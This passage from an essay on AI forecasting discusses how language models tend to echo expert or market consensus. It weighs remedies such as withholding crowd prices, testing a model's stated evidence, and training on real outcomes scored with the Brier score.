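A user can easily ask a model for the consensus and for its own estimate separately. If the two numbers match, the user knows that the answer may add nothing to what is already in the news. If they differ, the user can ask why. But this remedy has had little direct testing, and it depends on the model reporting the consensus correctly. A model may get the average roughly right but badly understate the disagreement, as GPT-5.4 did when it played executives answering a survey for the first time. It would help to ask for the range of expert opinion as well as the middle, and to check both against a published survey where one exists.

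There is better evidence for withholding crowd prices until the model has answered. In the tests by Alur and colleagues, this made a model with web search only slightly less accurate, and it gives the user a forecast to compare or average with the price. The user has to block pages that quote the odds, or the model will see the price in its search results. A model without search usually forecasts too poorly for withholding the price to be worthwhile.

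Asking what evidence would change the number is useful if the reader tests the answer. An explanation alone is a weak safeguard. In the datasets of Berger and colleagues, AI systems explained their advice in 16 experimental conditions, and the independent procedure was still clearly more accurate in 11 of them. Explained advice did better in three, all in a study where people without help were barely better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews. Expert dermatologists did no better with explained advice than with plain advice.

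When a reader asks a model what would change its forecast, the answer is testable if it names an event and a new probability. Suppose a model estimates a 40% chance that a drug wins approval, rising to 70% if a coming trial succeeds and falling to 20% if it fails. These estimates are consistent only if the trial has a 40% chance of success, and the reader can ask for that probability in a new conversation. In another conversation, the reader can describe a successful trial and check whether the estimate rises to about 70%. If it stays near 40%, the model was not using the evidence it named. Passing the test shows that the model responds to evidence in the prompt, but the original 40% could still be inherited from the training text.

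Training on real outcomes comes closest to addressing the cause, because it changes what the developer rewards. If raters reward answers near the consensus, a model does best by repeating it. Scoring forecasts against outcomes with the Brier score instead makes the best forecast q, the rate at which such events happen, whatever the consensus is. Where the consensus is 20% and q is 60%, a model that repeats the consensus scores 0.16 worse per question on average than one that answers 60%, so training on outcomes should move its forecasts away from the consensus.

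Outcomes are noisy, though, so it can take many questions to show which forecast is better. When the consensus is 20% and q is 60%, it takes about 24 independent questions for the better forecast to lead by two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. When q is 25%, it takes about 1,200. Training on outcomes should therefore correct large, repeated errors much sooner than small ones. If the prompt contains a market price that is usually close to q, the same reward will train the model to copy it, so developers would have to withhold prices during training too.

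The available results don't isolate the effect of such training. Harford reports that specialised AI forecasters score up to 68.8 on ForecastBench's index, well above ordinary models. But many of these systems also search more, follow a set research process or combine several models, and any of these could explain the lead. Begin and colleagues tested a related method, further training on tasks whose answers a program can check. Applied after preference training, it left the correlation between copies of Tulu 3 almost unchanged, at 0.83 compared with 0.80 before. Those tasks were not forecasts, but the result gives no reason to expect that rewarding correct answers will restore the variety that preference training removed.

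Astral Codex Ten expresses the hope that tested forecasters can supply AI's opinions on controversial matters. The developer would choose the method of reasoning that best predicted real events, then apply it to questions such as how a policy will turn out. Choosing by track record would be fairer than building in the views of a company or a government, and it would give a reason to trust an answer that departs from the consensus.

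The track record covers only questions that settle within months. Astral Codex Ten's author asked the same two systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI development, with cryptographic checks on data centres. They gave it 1% and 2.2%. He supports such a treaty and didn't change his mind, because he thought the question was too unlike those on which the systems had done well. His objection is reasonable, but anyone could raise it against an unwelcome forecast. Developers could test it by training a model on questions that settle within weeks and scoring it on questions that take years. Applying the results to human extinction would still require extrapolation, because no developer will ever have that outcome to train on.
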